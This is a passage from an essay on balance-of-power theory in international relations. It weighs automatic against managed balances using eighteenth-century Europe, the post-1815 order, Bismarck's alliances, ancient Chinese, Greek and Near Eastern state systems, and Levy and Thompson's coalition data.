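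The treaty that ended the War of the Austrian Succession in 1748 returned most of the conquered territory. It looks like the kind of moderate settlement Morgenthau had in mind, but it satisfied neither Britain nor France, and Sofka sees it as a temporary break in the conflict. Parisians coined the expression "as stupid as the peace", and skirmishes began almost at once in the Ohio Valley and the Caribbean.

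The strongest case is the Seven Years' War in Europe. Kaunitz, the Austrian chancellor, built an alliance with France and Russia to recover Silesia, which Frederick had seized in 1740, and, beyond that, to break up the Prussian kingdom. The leading minister of one old dynasty planned to ruin another with the help of two more courts, and no scruple about a fellow prince restrained them. Prussia survived through Frederick's generalship, British money, poor coordination among its enemies and a great deal of luck, since a new tsar who admired Frederick took Russia out of the war in 1762.

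Exhaustion could make the powers look moderate. In 1778 Austria and Prussia went to war again over Bavaria, but settled the next year after hardly any fighting. Sofka attributes this to their reluctance to risk large armies so soon after the last war. He interprets the first partition of Poland in a similar way. Catherine wanted to control the whole country and make large gains in the Balkans, but she was already fighting the Ottomans and did not want a German war as well, so she settled for sharing about a third of Poland with two other powers.

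Money was the limit in every case. In the years it was at war with France between 1689 and 1793, Britain spent an average of 67 per cent of its budget on the military, or between 75 and 85 per cent including debt payments. Most other governments could not borrow on that scale. Sofka compares their diplomacy to poker played by people who could not cover their bets, and calls the diplomats "frustrated Napoleons". In Sofka's view, Napoleon's aims were not new, but conscription and a reformed tax system gave him the means to pursue them.

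This explanation would remove the social process from Morgenthau's theory and leave only the mechanical one. A and B race until both reach the limit of their resources, and an observer mistakes their exhaustion for principled restraint. It would also attribute the collapse after 1789 to France finding a way to raise its limit, not to a decline in morality.

Sofka shows convincingly that the rulers of the time were not satisfied, but he sets a low bar for primacy. Frederick wanted Silesia, and Austria wanted Bavaria. Each hoped to be the leading power in Germany, a much smaller aim than Napoleon's wish to rule Europe from Spain to Poland. A state can want more than it has throughout a century without ever wanting to dictate to all the others. Morgenthau held that all rulers want more, so their ambition would not have surprised him, but he would have found Kaunitz harder to explain.

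Not every government took all it could. During the Seven Years' War, Britain captured the French islands of Guadeloupe and Martinique, and it had the ships to keep them. In 1761 the Duke of Bedford, who later negotiated the peace, warned that a British monopoly of naval power would be as dangerous to the liberties of Europe as Louis XIV had been and would unite the other naval powers against Britain. Britain returned the islands in 1763, but it was deep in debt and kept Canada, so the case is mixed evidence of restraint. Still, a leading politician in a victorious country argued that his own side was becoming too strong, and Sofka's account leaves little room for such reasoning. Bedford's fear of a coalition fits Bull's version of restraint better than Morgenthau's because it rests more on the expected reaction of other states than on conscience.

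The financial and moral explanations for restraint are also hard to separate. Eighteenth-century kings were short of money partly because, as Sofka says, their tax systems protected the nobility and the clergy. The same privileged class supplied Morgenthau's cosmopolitan society. A king who wanted Napoleon's resources would have had to attack the order he headed. The Revolution removed the fiscal limit and the aristocratic code at the same time, so we cannot tell from the wars that followed which of the two had restrained rulers.

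The years after 1815 are more informative because wars became rarer even though governments could tax and conscript far more effectively than before. If lack of means had been the only restraint, wars should have become larger and more frequent.

### Agreed rights after 1815

Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, tries to explain this peace. He writes that most historians consider Europe more stable between 1815 and 1854 than in any comparable period of the previous century. They usually credit some mixture of exhaustion, fear of revolution, conservative ideology, skilful statesmen and a restored balance of power. He thinks these explanations omit a change in the system itself.

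Exhaustion is a poor explanation for the great powers' cooperation after 1815, because earlier wars had also been exhausting. The Thirty Years' War was probably worse, and some statesmen longed for a lasting peace after every great war. Those of the early eighteenth century worked hard for one and achieved very little. After 1815 the powers repeatedly agreed on questions that could have led to war. They created an independent Greece and a neutral Belgium, twice acted together to rescue the Ottoman Empire, and kept civil wars in Spain and Portugal from becoming wars among themselves.

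Schroeder's best evidence comes from 1848–50. Revolutions broke out across much of the continent and discredited the conservative ideas that were supposed to have kept the peace. There were wars in northern Italy and in Schleswig-Holstein, on the border between Germany and Denmark. When it was over, the great powers had not fought one another, and no international boundary had moved. Sardinia had attacked Austria twice and lost both times. Austria made it pay an indemnity but took no land, whereas Frederick or Catherine would probably have demanded more.

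Schroeder came to call this order a "political equilibrium" and to distinguish it sharply from a balance of power. His definition, which Little quotes, describes a condition of stability, peace and "respect for rights and law", in which the leading powers together supervised international affairs and approved changes. States' enjoyment of recognised rights had to be in equilibrium, but their military strength could remain very unequal. Austria was much stronger than Sardinia, for example, but Sardinia's borders rested on a treaty that all the great powers had an interest in upholding. As Abbenhuis (2019) summarises it, the purpose was still to prevent any one power from dominating. A political equilibrium therefore meets Vattel's test, though by different means from those Gulick's rules describe.

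Schroeder accepted that the eighteenth century had rules, including compensation, indemnities, the use of alliances to gain power, and respect for honour and prestige, and that statesmen mostly obeyed them. But he thought the rules themselves caused instability. A government that followed the rule of compensation would take a third party's land, which Schroeder, as quoted by Little, judged "indistinguishable from naked aggression". The partition of Poland was quite proper under these rules.

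This is a stronger objection to Morgenthau than Sofka's, because it accepts his premise that shared standards governed the aristocratic world but denies that they produced restraint. The consensus he describes was strongest before 1789 and much weaker afterwards, yet the powers behaved better in the later period. He could answer that he never promised peace and that he credited the consensus only with limiting war aims and preserving the members of the system. The later period also does well by that measure. Until the unification of Italy, the only state to lose its independence with the great powers' approval or indifference was tiny Cracow, which Austria annexed in 1846.

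Schroeder and Morgenthau disagree partly about terminology. Little observes that Schroeder reserves "balance of power" for eighteenth-century practices, whereas Morgenthau thought that the balance had continued after 1815 under new rules. Like Schroeder, Morgenthau described the period after Vienna as government by the great powers, and their accounts of the Belgian settlement largely agree. Morgenthau could still claim that a tolerable balance requires common standards if he gave up the claim that the society of princes had provided the best ones.

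Morgenthau would find it harder to keep his emphasis on conscience, because Schroeder argues that the peace came less from statesmen's inclinations than from what the system allowed them to do. During the Crimean War, Lord Palmerston wanted to take a great deal of territory and power from Russia, a thoroughly eighteenth-century aim, but he could not get the neutrals to join him or even win over his own cabinet, and the map hardly changed. In April 1859 Cavour, the prime minister of Sardinia, was close to resigning because European diplomacy had blocked the war he wanted with Austria, until Austria saved him by sending an ultimatum. Bismarck took office in Prussia in 1862 and needed four years to manoeuvre Austria into a war on the right terms. Both men found wars hard to start and easy to finish, the reverse of Frederick the Great's experience.

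None of these three men restrained himself out of respect for the order of 1815. Others restrained or at least delayed them by refusing to treat a war of expansion as normal. That looks more like Bull's institution than Morgenthau's moral consensus, but it had a weakness. Britain and Russia were far more secure than the other powers, and Schroeder himself describes them as hegemonic, with spheres outside Europe that they did not have to share. They gave up little by respecting existing rights, and Slantchev makes a similar point about their satisfaction with the Vienna borders. Prussia had more to gain by disregarding those rights, and when Bismarck fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, no other great power went to war to stop him.

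## The skill and freedom of action that a managed balance needs

Bismarck did more than anyone else to break up the order of 1815. After 1871 he spent nearly two decades protecting the new order he had made, relying much more on alliances than on shared norms. His methods were difficult to manage. Inis Claude's general conditions for a manually operated balance help to explain why Bismarck's arrangements worked while he was in office and broke down so soon afterwards.

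### Claude's conditions

Claude thought that states could manage a balance deliberately only if power was spread among several major states. Among five great powers, a state that loses one ally may find another, but if there are only two, neither can gain or lose an ally of comparable power. Each then has little to manage except its own armaments.

Leaders also had to be free to change partners, which is difficult if their voters hate the new ally or the alliance conflicts with their ideology. Diplomats had to be competent enough to calculate relative power and adjust policy to it, which is harder when the sources of power change quickly.

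War had to be limited but still usable. A coalition restrains a strong state largely by threatening to fight it, and nobody will believe the threat if war would ruin everyone. The losing state also had to survive, as Gulick's rule of moderation requires.

Finally, the main powers had to agree broadly that the system of independent states should continue. This condition resembles Morgenthau's moral consensus but can involve less agreement, since rulers who share no religion or manners can still agree not to abolish one another's states.

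Claude thought that most of these conditions had weakened by the middle of the twentieth century. Two superpowers had replaced the five or six great powers of earlier Europe, and their ideologies made a change of allies hard to imagine. New weapons could alter the distribution of power within a few years, and nuclear weapons had made an all-out war between the superpowers close to suicidal.

Public opinion had also reduced leaders' freedom. In 1914, according to American Foreign Relations' *Balance of Power 1914 1945*, none of the warring governments could justify its part in the war in terms of the balance of power. Germany's defenders had to argue that its survival was at stake, and the Allies had to argue that German militarism threatened an otherwise peaceable civilisation. A government that has told its people this will find it hard to make a moderate peace and then treat the enemy as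 a possible ally.

Democracies can still change allies, however. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union from 1941, and within ten years of victory both West Germany and Japan were American allies against it. Voters accepted these reversals when the new danger seemed great enough. Nuclear weapons also made a balance easier to manage in one respect, because a state with enough of them to survive an attack and retaliate need not measure its rival's strength very exactly.

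### What Claude concluded

Claude listed these conditions as an analyst of other people's theory, not as an advocate of the managed balance. His *Power and International Relations* starts from the danger that mankind will destroy or permanently maim itself. He thought that people could not eliminate the power to kill and so had to find ways of managing it, and he warned against seeking peace at any price. In *The Management of Power in the Changing United Nations* (1961), he had already called the management of states' power relations the central problem of the time.

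He therefore compared the balance with two other methods of management, collective security and world government. He found it the most realistic of the three, though a realistic method can still be dangerous. He thought it would be more reliable if states also used the United Nations to help settle their disputes.

His later remarks don't make him an advocate either. In *The balance of power revisited* he still called his verdict mixed, and Andersen cites the article for the complaint that the concept is vague.

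### Five abilities

Some of Claude's conditions describe circumstances, such as the number of great powers, that no diplomat can create at will. The others imply abilities that the people managing a balance must have. Gulick's list of means covers what a balancing statesman should do, and these abilities are what he needs in order to do it:

1. Estimating power well enough to notice a dangerous state while a coalition can still outweigh it.
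2. Reading intentions, which includes distinguishing a state that wants a province from one that wants to dominate, and working out what each possible ally fears.
3. Switching partners when the danger moves, despite old quarrels and opposition at home.
4. Making promises that allies will rely on and enemies will take seriously.
5. Stopping short of total victory, so that a beaten enemy survives and might later become a partner.

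The third and fourth abilities conflict, much as Gulick's freedom to change sides conflicts with dependable coalitions. One remedy is to promise less. A government's three-year promise to stay neutral in wars its partner did not start is easier to keep than a promise of unconditional help.

The abilities can also partly replace one another. A minister who correctly sees that a neighbour has no wish to attack can manage with a poor estimate of its army. But if he misreads the neighbour's intentions, even an exact count of its soldiers may not save him from defeat.

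### Bismarck's four treaties

Germany had strong neighbours on both sides. Mitchell (2021), in *Mastering the Multi-Front Challenge*, a paper written for the Pentagon, argues that a state in this position cannot simply arm itself against everyone, because doing so may provoke the coalition it fears. Bismarck wrote in 1877 that a French newspaper had accused him of having "le cauchemar des coalitions", the nightmare of coalitions, and that a German minister was right to have it. He wanted every power except France to need Germany, and wanted their relations with one another to keep them from combining against it. He later told a Russian diplomat that in a Europe of five great powers, a state should try to be in a group of three.

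Bismarck's earlier wars had left Austria as a potential ally and France as a lasting enemy. In 1866 he persuaded the king of Prussia to stop short of Vienna and take no Austrian land, although Austria had to give up Venetia to Italy. Five years later Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France and demanded an indemnity of five billion francs. France might have wanted revenge in any case, but the annexation made reconciliation much less likely. Bismarck had shown the fifth ability towards Austria but not towards France, and his later alliances, which included Austria but not France, reflect this.

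| Treaty | Main promise | Ability most in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Alliance, 1879: Germany, Austria-Hungary | Fight together if Russia attacks either | Making believable promises |
| Three Emperors' Alliance, 1881: Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia | Stay neutral if one of the three is at war with a fourth great power | Reading intentions |
| Triple Alliance, 1882: Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy | Defend Italy, and Italy to defend Germany, against an unprovoked French attack | Estimating power |
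| Reinsurance Treaty, 1887: Germany, Russia | Stay neutral in the other's wars, unless Germany attacks France or Russia attacks Austria-Hungary | Switching partners |

The promise of 1879 was believable because Germany had a strong interest in keeping it. If Russia destroyed Austria-Hungary, Germany would face Russia and France alone. But even in a monarchy where he did not need to consult the voters, Bismarck could not change partners at will. The German emperor strongly objected to an alliance against the tsar, his nephew, and gave way only after Bismarck threatened to resign.

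An alliance against Russia risked driving it towards France, but Bismarck expected Russia to move closer to Germany because it was isolated after a quarrel with Britain and Austria-Hungary over the Balkans and feared that the British navy would enter the Black Sea. Within two years, Germany had gained Russia as a partner while keeping Austria-Hungary, through an agreement among the three that also supported keeping foreign warships out of the Turkish Straits.

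Italy was useful to Bismarck mainly because of its position. Italy wanted Austrian territory, so Austria-Hungary would have had to leave troops on the Italian border during a war with Russia. Under the 1882 treaty, Italy would stay neutral in such a war. The year before, Bismarck had encouraged France to take Tunis, which Italy had wanted for itself, and Italy was angry enough to join the powers opposed to France. Bismarck's estimate of Italy was sound for the 1880s, but Italy still wanted Austrian land, as its later change of sides showed.

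The agreement of 1881 broke down when Russia and Austria-Hungary quarrelled over Bulgaria. In 1887 Russia refused to renew a treaty that included Austria-Hungary, so Bismarck made a secret one with Russia alone.

Germany could honour both the new treaty and the Dual Alliance, although they seem to conflict. If Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, Germany could fight for Austria-Hungary under the Dual Alliance without breaking the new treaty. If Austria-Hungary attacked Russia, Germany would stay neutral, as the new treaty required and the Dual Alliance allowed. Both powers therefore had a reason not to start a war. If it was unclear who had attacked, as in a Balkan incident that each blamed on the other, Germany would decide. This gave Bismarck a good deal of influence over both powers, but they had to trust his judgement.

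The same treaty shows how close Bismarck was to promising too much. In a secret addition, Germany offered Russia diplomatic support and friendly neutrality if the tsar had to defend the entrance to the Black Sea. That same year, he encouraged Britain, Austria-Hungary and Italy to agree to resist Russian expansion in the region. Both sides could rely on him only as long as neither knew about his dealings with the other.

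Bismarck also weakened the treaty himself, though it was supposed to keep Russia away from France. Mitchell counts the strategic use of foreign investment among the supports of Bismarck's system, but in November 1887, less than five months after the treaty, Bismarck told Germany's central bank to stop accepting Russian bonds as security for loans. This was his most serious mistake with Russia, because Russia began to borrow in Paris instead and French savers soon had a large stake in its future.

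### What failed after 1890

In March 1890 the new emperor, Wilhelm II, forced Bismarck out, mostly because they disagreed over domestic policy. The Reinsurance Treaty would expire in June, and Russia wanted to renew it for six years. Wilhelm told the Russian ambassador that he would agree, but his officials advised against it, and within days he changed his mind. The reversal gave Russia less reason to trust German promises.

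The officials had serious concerns that the treaty violated the spirit of the alliance with Austria-Hungary, and that Russia could wreck that alliance by revealing it. Bismarck himself, by then retired and angry, leaked the secret in 1896. The new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, a general without diplomatic experience, reportedly said that Bismarck could juggle five balls at once but that he himself could manage only two.

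Caprivi sensibly chose a policy he could manage, but this simpler policy still depended on reading Russia correctly, and the new leaders misjudged Russia. They doubted that the tsar, an absolute monarch, would ally with a republic. In July 1891 he welcomed a French naval squadron and stood bareheaded for the "Marseillaise", the anthem of the French Revolution. French and Russian generals signed a military convention in 1892 that came into force in January 1894. Each country would fight Germany if Germany attacked the other, and both would mobilise their armies if any member of the Triple Alliance mobilised.

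Mitchell blames the collapse on successors who abandoned Bismarck's limits and tried to subdue threats in several directions by force. This describes later German military planning fairly well, since the army prepared to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. It explains the events of 1890 less convincingly. Caprivi wanted to reduce Germany's commitments, not make conquests, and the immediate failures were a broken promise and a bad guess about Russia.

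France and Russia might have allied even if Bismarck had stayed. French loans to Russia had already begun, German tariffs on grain hurt Russian exporters, and Russia still resented German support for Austria-Hungary. The Reinsurance Treaty also allowed Russia to defend France against a German attack, which was Russia's main promise to France in 1894, so on paper Russia could have kept both agreements. Renewing the treaty would probably have delayed the alliance with France, but it might not have prevented it.

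Bismarck's success was distinct from the balance of power. By 1890 Germany was probably the strongest state on the continent, and his alliances had kept the others from combining against it. Mitchell himself treats the general peace as a by-product of German security. When Russia and France joined forces, they made the distribution of power more even. A believer in automatic balances can argue that two states threatened by a stronger one finally combined against it, as the theory predicts, and that Bismarck's skill had only delayed this.

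This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the balance itself collapsed in 1890, but the new balance was more dangerous in one way. Bismarck's treaties gave both Austria-Hungary and Russia a reason to avoid starting a war in the Balkans, whereas the new promises to mobilise could draw France into a quarrel that began there. Even so, the great powers of Europe did not fight one another for another twenty years, so Bismarck's talent cannot have been the only thing keeping them at peace.

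### Fragility and institutions

A balance that depends on a statesman as skilled as Bismarck is in trouble when an ordinary minister replaces him. Mitchell quotes Metternich comparing his own diplomacy to a spider's web that could withstand a light attack but not "a mighty gust of wind". *The elusive explanation* (1989), an article on the origins of the First World War, quotes Churchill's 1923 judgement that the problem had been far beyond "the limited minds even of the ablest men". Instinct cannot make up for missing talent either. In *The Balance of Power*, a history of the idea, Sheehan argues that balancing is not instinctive and that the approach grew out of unusual circumstances in seventeenth-century Europe. If so, each generation of leaders has to learn how to balance, and some will fail to do so.

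Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new minister has an 80 per cent chance of being competent, whoever else is in office. If a balance depends on one country's chief minister, as Bismarck's system largely did, the chance of four competent ministers in a row is 41 per cent. Germany had four chancellors between Bismarck's fall and the outbreak of war in 1914. If the balance instead needs competent ministers in all five great powers at the same time, the chance is 33 per cent, but it rises to 74 per cent if the balance can survive one incompetent minister among the five. The comparison suggests that tolerance for mistakes can matter more than finding exceptional people.

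Institutions can provide this tolerance. In Mitchell's account, Metternich drew France and Russia into regular consultation among the great powers, which put the general equilibrium ahead of one-off conquests and spared Austria military burdens it could not bear. Bismarck's system rested on overlapping alliances, several of which were secret and had to be renewed every few years. Metternich fell from power in March 1848, at the start of the revolutions that Schroeder discusses, but the great powers still avoided war with one another. Their habits of consultation outlasted him and helped keep the peace, although exhaustion and fear of revolution probably helped too.

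Institutions help with some of the five abilities more than others. Regular meetings make intentions easier to read, and exchanges of military information can improve estimates of power. A public treaty with several guarantors is more believable than a secret one, because a government that breaks it offends more states. A peace conference that gives the loser a seat, as Vienna did, makes it easier to stop short of total victory. But the more a government binds itself to an institution or a public treaty, the harder it becomes to leave an ally in time, so institutions make diplomats' work easier but also limit their freedom to switch partners.

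Someone also has to want to use the institution. Mitchell argues that consultation brought security only because Metternich and Bismarck used it to keep most of the major powers on their side, or at least out of open conflict with them. During the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, ambassadors of the great powers met in London under the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and helped keep the fighting from spreading. In July 1914 Grey proposed another conference. The procedure was familiar and the diplomats were available, but Germany refused to take part.

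## What the historical record shows about automatic and managed balances

If balances of power form automatically, they should have appeared wherever several states lived under anarchy and wanted to survive (Waltz's two requirements), even where nobody had the idea of a balance. If they are contrived, they should have appeared mainly where leaders had the idea and acted on it.

Modern European history cannot show which of the two views is right because Europe met the conditions for both. Its states competed for survival with no ruler over them, and their ministers argued about the balance and named it in treaties. If Sofka is right that the eighteenth-century powers wanted primacy and lacked only the money, we cannot even be sure that the ministers meant what they wrote. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, add that scholars developed the theory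 from European evidence, so more European cases could count against it but could not show that it holds elsewhere.

Europe was also lucky to have outside powers nearby. The German historian Ludwig Dehio pointed out that new powers, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering from the edges and counterbalancing the strongest state in the centre. A system without such neighbours might have fallen to one conqueror, whatever its statesmen believed.

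Outside Europe, the two conditions can come apart, and each combination tells us something different.

| | A balance lasted | One power came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders had the idea of a balance | Fits both views | Counts against the automatic view; the idea was not enough |
| Leaders lacked the idea | Counts against the contrived view | Counts against the automatic view; fits the contrived view |

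### Eight systems outside modern Europe

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth collected eight case studies, which they and their co-authors also reported in the journal article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). The cases cover the Middle East under Assyria (900–600 BCE), the Greek city-states and Persia, the Greek world around 200 BCE, the expansion of the Roman republic, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

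Kaufman and colleagues tested the claims that states usually respond to a threat of hegemony by balancing and that balance is therefore the normal condition of a system. They counted a system as balanced if it had two or more great powers, and as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. Under this definition, the Roman Empire counts as dominating its system even though it never controlled the Parthians or the larger German tribes.

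Rome could not dictate to Parthia, so a defender of the theory could argue that Vattel's test was still met. But if one independent neighbour were enough to make a system balanced, hardly any empire in history could count against the theory.

Their rule for behaviour was stricter, counting an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might dominate the whole system. In the 730s BCE, for example, Damascus and Israel put pressure on the smaller kingdom of Judah, whose king paid Assyria to help him. Locally, Judah was a weak state finding an ally against two stronger ones, but its action counts as bandwagoning under the rule because Assyria was the strongest power in the region. Assyria took Damascus in 732 and Israel's capital about ten years later, and Judah had to go on paying tribute.

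In these cases, hegemony resulted "over and over again". The editors therefore also asked whether states had at least tried to balance, since the theory might be right that states try to balance even if it is wrong that balancing prevents hegemony.

Some states did try to balance against Assyria. In 853 BCE about a dozen rulers led by the king of Damascus fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria, and they seem to have held it back for some years. But an empire can lose a campaign and try again, and a coalition against it has to hold together each time. From the 740s, Assyrian kings turned more of the lands they conquered into provinces under governors they could dismiss. These provinces supplied regular taxes and soldiers, whereas earlier conquests had brought plunder and unreliable vassals.

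Kaufman and colleagues treat this as a general cause of hegemony, because a state that is better at exploiting what it conquers can more easily overturn a balance. In the five-power example, the outcome depended on how much of its victims' strength A could use, and administrative skill increases that share.

According to the theory, rivals will copy whatever makes the leading state strong, but the reforms usually hurt powerful people at home. A king who wants professional governors has to take offices away from noble families, who may prefer a weak kingdom in which they keep their privileges. Rulers may therefore know exactly what they need to copy and still fail to do it.

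Babylon and the Medes destroyed Assyria's capital in 612 BCE, and someone who expects balances to return can cite Assyria's fall as evidence. But Assyria had by then been dominant for about a century, and within another century Persia ruled a larger empire than Assyria ever had.

India's history was similar. Around 600 BCE the north-east contained many kingdoms and republics, and by the middle of the third century BCE one of the kingdoms, Magadha, had grown into an empire covering most of the subcontinent. As it expanded, Magadha conquered the Vajjian confederacy, a league of republics. According to Buddhist tradition, Magadha's king first sent a minister who pretended to be an exile and spent several years turning the league's leaders against one another.

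East Asia is the most awkward case for the view that shared norms favour a balance. China was by far the strongest state for most of the period from 1300 to 1900. Korea and Vietnam acknowledged the Chinese emperor as their superior while largely running their own affairs. David Kang explains the stability of this order partly by China's power and the benefits of trade, but also by a shared belief that China belonged at the top.

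This result fits the view of the English School historian Adam Watson, who thought that whether a system tends towards balance or hierarchy depends a good deal on its culture. It also means that Bull's argument needs a qualification, because common rules and institutions can make a hegemony more stable too. A contrived balance therefore needs rules that specifically favour the independence of several great powers.

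### The problem of counting years

To see how typical their cases were, Kaufman and colleagues also counted how many decades systems spent with one, two or more great powers, using a database that covers most of known international history. This is a reasonable measure of whether balance is normal, but the result depends on where the count begins and ends.

China illustrates the problem. Its states competed from at least 656 BCE, where some accounts begin, until Qin conquered the last of them in 221 BCE, 435 years later. Qin was plainly dominant only in the last few decades, so the system was balanced for about nine-tenths of this time. Extending the count to the end of the Han dynasty in 220 CE adds about 440 years in which, apart from some civil wars, one empire ruled, and the balanced share falls below half. The earlier end date is suitable for studying how long a balance can last, and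 the later one for studying what it is likely to turn into.

The distinction slightly supports the automatic view, because something must have sustained a balance that lasted four centuries. But the comparison contradicts Waltz's claim that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

### Stopping one hegemon and making another

The best ancient evidence for the automatic view comes from Greece. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series on a history blog, finds repeated balancing there between 431 and 338 BCE, first against Athens, then Sparta, then Thebes. Persia paid for Sparta's fleet against Athens and later financed Sparta's enemies. The last coalition, against Macedon, failed. The kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great continued to balance against one another until Rome overpowered them in the second century BCE.

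Ancient Greece, like Europe, fits both the automatic and the contrived view, at least until Macedon won. In 353 BCE the orator Demosthenes told the Athenians that it was in their interest for both Sparta and Thebes to be weak, which is at least a local version of the balance-of-power idea. The historians Herbert Butterfield and Martin Wight thought the ancient world lacked this idea, and so denied that it had a balance-of-power system. If they were right, Greek balancing would instead be good evidence against the contrived view.

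Coalitions also tried to stop Rome. ACOUP counts two, arguably three, "wars of containment" that Rome won on its way to hegemony. The first was the Third Samnite War (298–290 BCE), in which Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls fought together in Italy. States recognised the danger and joined forces, as the theory predicts, but were still defeated.

Farther east, balancing helped Rome. In 204 BCE a small child inherited the throne of Egypt, one of three great Greek kingdoms. The kings of the other two, Macedon and Syria, reportedly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions. Rhodes and Pergamum, smaller states that felt threatened, asked Rome to intervene. Rome defeated Macedon in 197 and Syria in about 190, after which nobody in the region could resist it. Rome gave Rhodes and Pergamum land at first, but within 35 years of their appeal it was damaging Rhodes's trade to punish it for disloyalty.

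Their choice was reasonable at the time. Macedon was close and Rome was far away, and Kaufman and colleagues note that distance often leads states to join a stronger but remote power against a weaker one nearby. The same thing happened in Mexico after 1519, when Tlaxcala joined the Spanish against the Aztecs. In both cases, the outside power that local states brought in to balance a neighbor went on to end the system.

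The behaviour of Macedon and Syria fits a pattern that *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* describes. In a system of three great powers, when one suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. The paper's cases are the Greek kingdoms of the third century BCE and two periods of Chinese history.

Suppose that states A and B each have a strength of 40 and state C has 20. If A alone absorbs C, it will have 60 to B's 40, so B cannot let this happen, and A cannot let B absorb C either. Both may prefer that C survive, but neither can trust the other to leave it alone. Morgenthau thought that two rivals would keep a weak third state independent because neither could let the other have it. The same fear can destroy the weak state if each rival thinks it can seize that state first.

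### How Qin conquered the Chinese states

By the fourth century BCE, seven large states were competing for power in China: Qin, Chu, Qi, Yan, Zhao, Wei and Han. They had ambassadors, alliances and conscript armies. The political scientist Victoria Hui compared them with early modern Europe in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) and wrote the chapter on China for Kaufman and colleagues. She asked why two systems that looked so similar ended so differently.

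Hui argues that balancing always has to compete with strategies of domination. An ambitious state can strengthen itself through reform and keep its enemies apart. She sees the difficulties of forming a coalition as something a clever conqueror can exploit, while other theorists treat them as a background condition. Neither balance nor empire is inevitable, and the outcome depends on which side uses its strategies better.

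In the early fourth century BCE, Qin, the eventual winner, was weaker than Wei. From 356, Qin's minister Shang Yang gave soldiers ranks and land for killing enemies, registered households for taxes and military service, and shifted power from hereditary nobles to appointed officials. Other states made similar reforms, some of them earlier, but none carried them so far. Qin also lay in the west behind mountains, with a single pass controlling the main approach, and in 316 it conquered the rich farmland of Sichuan.

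The other states understood the danger Qin posed. Diplomats distinguished "vertical" alliances, which joined states from north to south against Qin, from "horizontal" ones, which attached individual states to Qin. The Chinese states therefore had the idea of deliberate balancing, and they repeatedly acted on it.

| Year (BCE) | Coalition against Qin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | Five states, without effective help from Qi | Qin won; the next year Qi attacked two of the members |
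| 298–296 | Qi, Han and Wei | The allies broke through the pass, and Qin returned some land |
| 287 | Five states | It broke up without much fighting, and Qi attacked the smaller state of Song |
| 247 | Five states under a prince of Wei | The allies drove Qin back, but Wei soon dismissed the prince |
| 241 | Five states, without Qi | The allies retreated |

Qin lost to coalitions in 296 and 247 BC, long after its reforms, but the allies could not stay together after a victory.

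Qin's rivals probably made their worst mistake by following the rules of balancing. Qi annexed Song in 286 BCE and looked like the next hegemon. Two years later Yan, Zhao, Han and Wei invaded Qi with Qin's support, and Yan's army occupied nearly all of it for about five years. Qi recovered its independence but not its strength. The coalition had crippled the one eastern state that could have matched Qin. When there are two possible hegemons, an attack on one helps the other, and the four states misjudged which was the greater threat.

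Qin then made sure distant states had a reason to stand aside. Its minister Fan Ju advised the king to befriend distant states and attack nearby ones. In 260, when a Qin army had trapped Zhao's main force at Changping, Zhao asked Qi for grain. An adviser warned Qi's king that Zhao protected Qi as the lips protect the teeth. The king refused to send the grain, and Qin destroyed Zhao's army.

Qin also divided states from within. After its defeat in 247, it spent a large sum spreading rumours in Wei that the victorious prince wanted the throne, and the king removed him from command. Zhao later executed its best general after Qin bribed a court favourite. Between 230 and 221 Qin conquered the six remaining states one after another. Qi's chief minister had taken Qin's money and advised against helping the others. Qi was the last to be attacked and surrendered almost without a fight.

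Most of these stories come from a history written more than a century later and a collection of tales about clever advisers, so they may exaggerate what bribes and speeches achieved. Qin's rivals might have been divided mostly by their own quarrels, and Sichuan's harvests and Shang Yang's army might have been enough to beat them. But whatever the cause, the sequence of wars makes it clear that the rivals failed to combine.

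The Qin conquest is strong evidence against an automatic tendency to balance, since all seven states wanted to survive and several centuries of anarchy had favoured hard and competent governments. The conquest is less damaging to the contrived view, though it shows that understanding balancing and being good at diplomacy are not enough to produce a balance. Qin's ministers prevented one by reading their neighbours' fears accurately and changing partners when it suited them, the same abilities Bismarck later used to isolate France.

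China may also have lacked the last of Claude's conditions, agreement that several states should continue to exist. The philosopher Mencius, who lived through much of this period, told a king that the world would be settled when it was united. But Europeans also dreamed of universal empire, so a belief in unification cannot explain the whole difference.

### European coalitions on land and at sea

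In a 2005 article, Jack Levy and William Thompson looked at all of Europe's leading land powers from 1495 to 1999 and asked whether other great powers allied against them. They wanted more systematic evidence than the familiar list of failed conquerors, which is suspect since people remember Louis XIV and Napoleon precisely because coalitions formed against them.

They found that great powers were significantly more likely to ally against the leading state once it held about a third or more of the great powers' total military strength. Below that level, they found no clear tendency to balance.

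This threshold suggests that automatic balancing starts late. In the five-power region, A passes a third of the total only after absorbing E, when B and C are the only pair left that can stop it. If real states behave similarly, the coalition tends to form when it is most needed but has the least room for error.

The tendency has large exceptions. In 1816 Russia had more than half of the great powers' soldiers, but the alliance that Austria, Britain and France had formed the year before had already lapsed, and no great power fought Russia until the Crimean War. This may be because, as Slantchev argues, the settlement of 1815 had left Russia satisfied.

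*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compares this European pattern with coalitions against the leading sea power over five centuries. Balancing was much less frequent at sea. As naval power became more concentrated, balancing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and great powers formed more and larger alliances with the leader than against it.

Their explanation is that sea powers mostly want access to markets, whereas a dominant army can take a neighbour's capital. A British fleet could ruin French trade but not occupy Paris by itself. Crowe had hoped that other nations would tolerate British supremacy at sea for a similar reason.

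The difference is also evidence about motives. If statesmen had been trying to prevent any power from becoming preponderant, they should have worried about naval power as well. Bedford did worry about it in 1761, and France, Spain and the Dutch fought Britain together two decades later, but most governments seem to have reacted to dangers on their own borders. This seems to fit Waltz's account of self-interested states better than Gulick's account of statesmen protecting the system, although a supporter of Gulick could reply that the European doctrine was never meant to cover the oceans.

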